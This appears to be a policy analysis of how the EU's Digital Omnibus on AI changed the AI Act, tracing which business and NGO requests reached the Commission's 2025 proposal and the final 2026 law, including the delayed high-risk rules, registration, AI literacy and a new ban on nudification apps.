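The European Commission dealt with the effects on people's rights in one paragraph. In the call, it had expected no negative consequences for fundamental rights, but it now accepted that a delay could postpone the Act's benefits for those rights. It weighed this against the risk that the rules would be unworkable or extremely costly, which would restrict the freedom to conduct a business, and concluded that the delay "appears proportionate". It did not estimate how many people would have to wait for protection or identify which protections mattered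 most to them.

The Commission expected the amendments to make no difference to safety because the requirements themselves would stay the same, but if a safety requirement starts a year late, people do not have its protection during that year.

EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) objects more broadly that the EU reopened the Act before some of its most important provisions had begun to apply. The timing also explains why there was so little evidence on costs. But waiting for evidence of actual compliance costs would have meant making companies pay the costs the Commission wanted to spare them.

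When the Jacques Delors Centre published *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, negotiations on the AI proposal were in their final stage. The think tank considered it too late for a proper assessment of that proposal, though parliamentary committees could still request one for the other half of the Digital Omnibus.

The Commission skipped impact assessments and public consultations for earlier proposals on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy because it considered them urgent. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined these cases in the *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026). The Ombudsman found several procedural failings, including poor records and late publication of the supporting analysis, that together amounted to maladministration. There is no known Ombudsman ruling on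 the Digital Omnibus.

The Commission did better on the Digital Omnibus in at least two respects: it held an open call for evidence, and the staff working document carries the same date as the proposals. But the European Ombudsman doubted that calls for evidence were enough when the Commission said it would make them its main form of consultation on urgent proposals. Such a call comes at the start, when the public knows little about the options, and people should also be able to comment on the Commission's preferred option once it has worked out the details. Respondents to the Digital Omnibus call had no such chance before the proposal, because the call did not mention a delay.

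## Which requests reached the November 2025 proposal and the 2026 law?

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the formal text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, included much of what businesses wanted. The Parliament and the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, then undid some of this and added rules of their own. The table shows what happened to the main requests in the proposal and in the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

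| Request | Proposal of 19 November 2025 | Final law of 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the high-risk rules (most businesses) | Yes, by up to 16 months for Annex III and 12 for Annex I, depending on when support is ready | Yes, by exactly 16 and 12 months |
| Do not postpone them (almost all NGOs) | No | No |
| More time to mark AI-generated output (businesses) | Until 2 February 2027 for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Until 2 December 2026 for the same systems |
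| Relief from the vague AI literacy duty (companies) | Duty moved to the Commission and governments | Companies keep a weaker duty |
| No registration of systems exempted from high-risk status (businesses) | Yes | No, but the form is shorter |
| No compulsory template for monitoring systems after sale (Bitkom and others) | Yes | Yes |
| More supervision by the AI Office (some businesses, many governments) | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |
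| Allow sensitive data for correcting bias in all AI systems (Google and others) | Yes | Yes |
| Allow it when "necessary", not "strictly necessary" (Bitkom and others) | Yes | No |
| Extend SME reliefs to small mid-caps (the Commission's own plan) | Yes | Yes |
| Move AI requirements for products into sector laws (Bitkom, DIGITALEUROPE) | No | For machinery only |
| Accept a data protection assessment instead of a fundamental rights one (Bitkom) | No | Companies may reuse the relevant parts |
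| Raise the threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk (Google) | No | No |
| Delete the chapter on general-purpose models (Meta) | No | No |

### A delay with a trigger

Under the proposal, the start of the high-risk rules depended on a decision by the Commission:

1. The Commission would confirm that companies had adequate support for complying, such as harmonised standards.
2. The rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after that decision, and to Annex I systems 12 months after it.
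3. If the Commission made no decision, the rules would apply anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

If the Commission had decided on 1 March 2027, for example, the rules would have applied to hiring software from 1 September 2027 and to medical devices from 1 March 2028. The Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides answering questions from national governments, gives 2 June 2027 as the last useful date for an Annex III decision, because the final deadline came six months later.

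The longest possible delays, 16 months for Annex III and 12 for Annex I, fall within the 6 to 24 months that businesses had suggested. Bitkom had wanted 24 months for both. But some businesses cared more about the time between the standards becoming available and the rules applying. Google had asked for at least 12 months in its comments on cybersecurity certification. The Commission offered 12 months for Annex I but only six for Annex III.

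The proposal did not guarantee that standards would be ready before the rules applied, because guidelines, which the Commission writes itself, could also count as adequate support. The Commission told governments that it was preparing guidelines to fill in for the most delayed standards. These guidelines could explain the rules but, unlike standards, would not bring a presumption of compliance. The proposal therefore addressed the complaint about unclear rules better than the complaint about missing standards.

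The Commission defended the trigger by pointing out that the original fixed dates had not matched the time the preparations needed. But nobody knew when the decision would come. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a law firm's guide, advised companies to keep working on compliance, partly because the proposal might not pass.

Business groups disagreed about whether the dates should be fixed. According to Niestadt, SME United, which represents small firms, wanted them tied to standards and official guidance. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted fixed dates. In March 2026 the Council and the Parliament's two lead committees chose fixed dates, and the final law includes them.

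Companies can now plan around a known date, and slow work by standards committees can't delay it. But fixed dates bring back the problem with the 2024 timetable, because the rules will apply whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards arrive at the end of 2026, the earliest date Bitkom expected, companies will have about 11 months before the Annex III rules apply, less than many say they need for a single standard. For people who wanted the protections early, fixed dates are worse than the proposal, because the rules can no longer start before the final deadline.

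### What else the delay postponed

vzbv had warned that a delay would weaken people's right to an explanation under Article 86 when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision about them. The European Commission confirmed this to governments. The article may formally apply earlier, but it has no practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. Someone refused a loan on the basis of an AI credit score must therefore wait until December 2027 for this right. The legislators could have started the classification rules and this right earlier than the technical requirements, but they postponed them together.

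The delay can also permanently exempt more systems. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules do not cover a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. The European Union tied this cut-off to the new dates and explained that if a provider sells one unit before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the unchanged version for years without meeting the requirements. The exemption is less useful to companies that often redesign their software, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

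According to the European Commission, railway companies asked for a general exemption for existing systems. Bitkom wanted an exemption for systems whose development had begun before August 2024. Neither got exactly what it asked for, but the later cut-off gives both more time to put systems on the market under the old conditions.

### What the Parliament and the Council took back

The legislators had to finish before 2 August 2026, the original Annex III date. The Council agreed its position on 13 March and the Parliament on 26 March. They had hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed over Annex I, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June, as recorded in its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the law entered into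 force on 27 July.

Their biggest change was to the Commission's plan for AI literacy. The Commission had wanted to replace companies' duty with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage training. According to the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a later set of slides for governments, the Commission had considered keeping companies' duty without penalties but feared that this would undermine the duty's purpose. This objection is odd, since the Commission's own proposal removed both the penalties and the duty.

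The final law requires companies to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. This addresses companies' main complaint, that nobody knew what a "sufficient" level was.

The legislators sided with critics of the Commission's proposal to drop a registration requirement. Under the 2024 text, a provider that decides its Annex III system is exempt from high-risk status must register it in a public EU database. The Commission argued that, without registration, providers would still have to document their reasoning, and authorities could still demand the documents, overrule the provider and impose fines.

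But an authority can only ask for documents about a system it knows exists. Civil society groups campaigned to restore registration, and the EU's data protection authorities opposed the change. The legislators kept the duty and removed two items from the form. The Commission itself estimates that registration costs a company about €100, so keeping the duty cost businesses very little.

The Commission proposed extending the permission to use sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to correct bias. The permission would cover all AI systems and models, including customer service chatbots and recommender systems, instead of only high-risk systems. The Commission also proposed loosening the condition for using the data from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The legislators accepted the extension but restored "strictly necessary". They also rejected Bitkom's request to let companies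 keep the data for continued monitoring, so companies must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

Providers of generative AI must mark their output in a machine-readable way, and many had complained about adding this to existing products. The Commission proposed six extra months, the Parliament's committees wanted three, and the final law gave them four, until 2 December 2026, but only for existing products.

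The legislators also gave national governments a delay that the Commission had not proposed. Each member state now has until August 2027, instead of August 2026, to make sure that a regulatory sandbox is available to companies.

### What they added

Manufacturers gained more from the negotiations than from the proposal. The legislators moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so machine makers will follow AI requirements written into machinery law. The Commission must add those requirements by August 2028 and keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Bitkom and DIGITALEUROPE wanted this approach for a much wider range of products. The Commission has proposed the same move for medical devices, but in a separate reform of medical device law.

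For the products left in Section A, the Commission must decide by August 2027 where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and may then limit the matching AI Act requirements. The dispute between Bitkom and vzbv lacked this requirement-by-requirement comparison.

The final law also narrows the meaning of "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Commission had planned to clarify the term in guidelines.

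The legislators' largest addition was a ban, unrelated to simplification, on "nudification" apps and other AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built to make such material and systems that can foreseeably make it and lack reasonable safeguards. It applies from 2 December 2026.

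The ban was not in the Commission's proposal. Spain proposed it to the other governments. Belgium, in comments on a draft, supported its aim but did not want it to delay the rest of the law. The Council and the Parliament's committees included it in March. The European Union justified the ban by pointing to the spread of these apps since it adopted the AI Act. The ban extended the Act's list of banned practices, although the Commission had presented the law as simplification.

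### Requests that went nowhere

The largest technology companies did not win their most ambitious requests. The threshold for systemic risk stayed at 10²⁵ operations, and the only change to the chapter on general-purpose models was a procedural one to its codes of practice. The legislators did not limit the copyright duties or shorten the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, so Meta did not get the narrower rules it wanted on biometrics and hiring. Google may still get part of what it wanted on exemptions, because the Commission promised guidelines on when they apply.

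Bitkom failed to get Article 82 removed, which lets authorities act against dangerous systems even if they comply with the Act. It also failed to win a presumption of compliance for systems that pass a sandbox test.

ACT | The App Association had asked for one portal for incident reports under several laws, including the AI Act. The Commission proposed a portal in the other half of the Digital Omnibus, but did not list the AI Act among the laws the portal would cover. This matched the position of Liberties, which wanted to keep the AI Act's reporting duty separate. The same proposal would also confirm that developers may, under certain conditions, rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data, which many US companies wanted.

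NGOs mainly wanted no delay, but every version of the law included one. They succeeded only later, when the legislators restored registration and the strict test for sensitive data and kept a literacy duty for companies.

### Did the responses cause the changes?

A match between a request and a change does not prove that the request caused the change. The Commission knew the standards were late and might have proposed a delay even if no company had written to it. For each change, it helps to know whether the Commission had planned it earlier and who else wanted it.

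The call had the least influence on the reliefs for small mid-caps. The Commission had defined this group of companies in May 2025 and was already proposing to extend SME reliefs to them in other laws. It also mentioned them in the call itself.

National governments probably influenced the AI Office's new powers more than businesses did. According to the European Commission, many member states had asked for more central supervision because they lacked money and could not find enough experts. The Parliament had strongly supported the idea when it negotiated the original Act. The office will now supervise AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. The companies will not have to deal with up to 27 national authorities, but the office can inspect their premises and fine them. Governments kept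 control of some sensitive areas, including law enforcement, border management and much of finance.

The delay also had supporters before the call. By the summer of 2025 the Polish government and 50 business leaders had suggested a pause, and DIGITALEUROPE had been leading industry demands to simplify the Act since early that year. The Commission discussed its simplification plans with governments in June and September. The call's wording, that application should match the availability of support, already resembled the trigger. The responses may have influenced the length of the delay or confirmed that businesses would welcome it, but the idea seems to predate them.

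On AI literacy, the Commission mainly cited the reality check and the AI Pact survey, so those consultations may have had more influence than the call for evidence.

The remaining changes concern marking, registration, monitoring after sale and sensitive data. The call's short passages on the AI Act mention none of them, but the Commission cited responses to the call in support of each. The clearest match between a request and a change is the move from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". Businesses wanted the wording aligned with the GDPR, and the Commission later gave governments the same reason for the change. On monitoring, the Commission told governments that it was following a "strong call by stakeholders", though in the staff working document it had credited "several business stakeholders" and participants in the reality check.

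Even in these cases, the Commission may have got the idea another way. It held many private meetings with companies and other groups in 2025, and some organisations sent their comments directly to officials instead of using the public portal. It also told governments that it had searched the whole Act for duties it could simplify, which may be how it found the registration rule. A draft from before 16 September would show which of these changes the Commission had already planned.

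Critics think industry's influence went much further. In January 2026 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued that Big Tech had shaped the EU's retreat from digital rights. Niestadt reports that they called the omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights" and objected to the delay, the end of registration and the wider use of sensitive data. Businesses had requested all three, and NGOs had opposed the delay before the Commission proposed it.

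Counting how many of each group's requests were adopted exaggerates the influence of business. The Commission had asked how to simplify the law, so companies suggested changes while most NGOs wanted to keep the rules as they were. Almost any simplification proposal would therefore look like a victory for companies. If large technology companies had controlled the result, the rules for general-purpose models, which affect them most directly, would probably have been weakened. Instead, those rules barely changed, and the AI Office gained power over the same companies.

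The Commission says it made targeted changes to solve practical problems and kept the level of protection. In support, it can cite the final deadlines in its proposal, the requests it refused and the respondents from all groups who had asked it not to overhaul the Act. Its account is fair for the monitoring template, which companies can replace with a plan suited to their own products. It is less convincing for AI literacy and registration, where the legislators lightened the burden without removing the duty.
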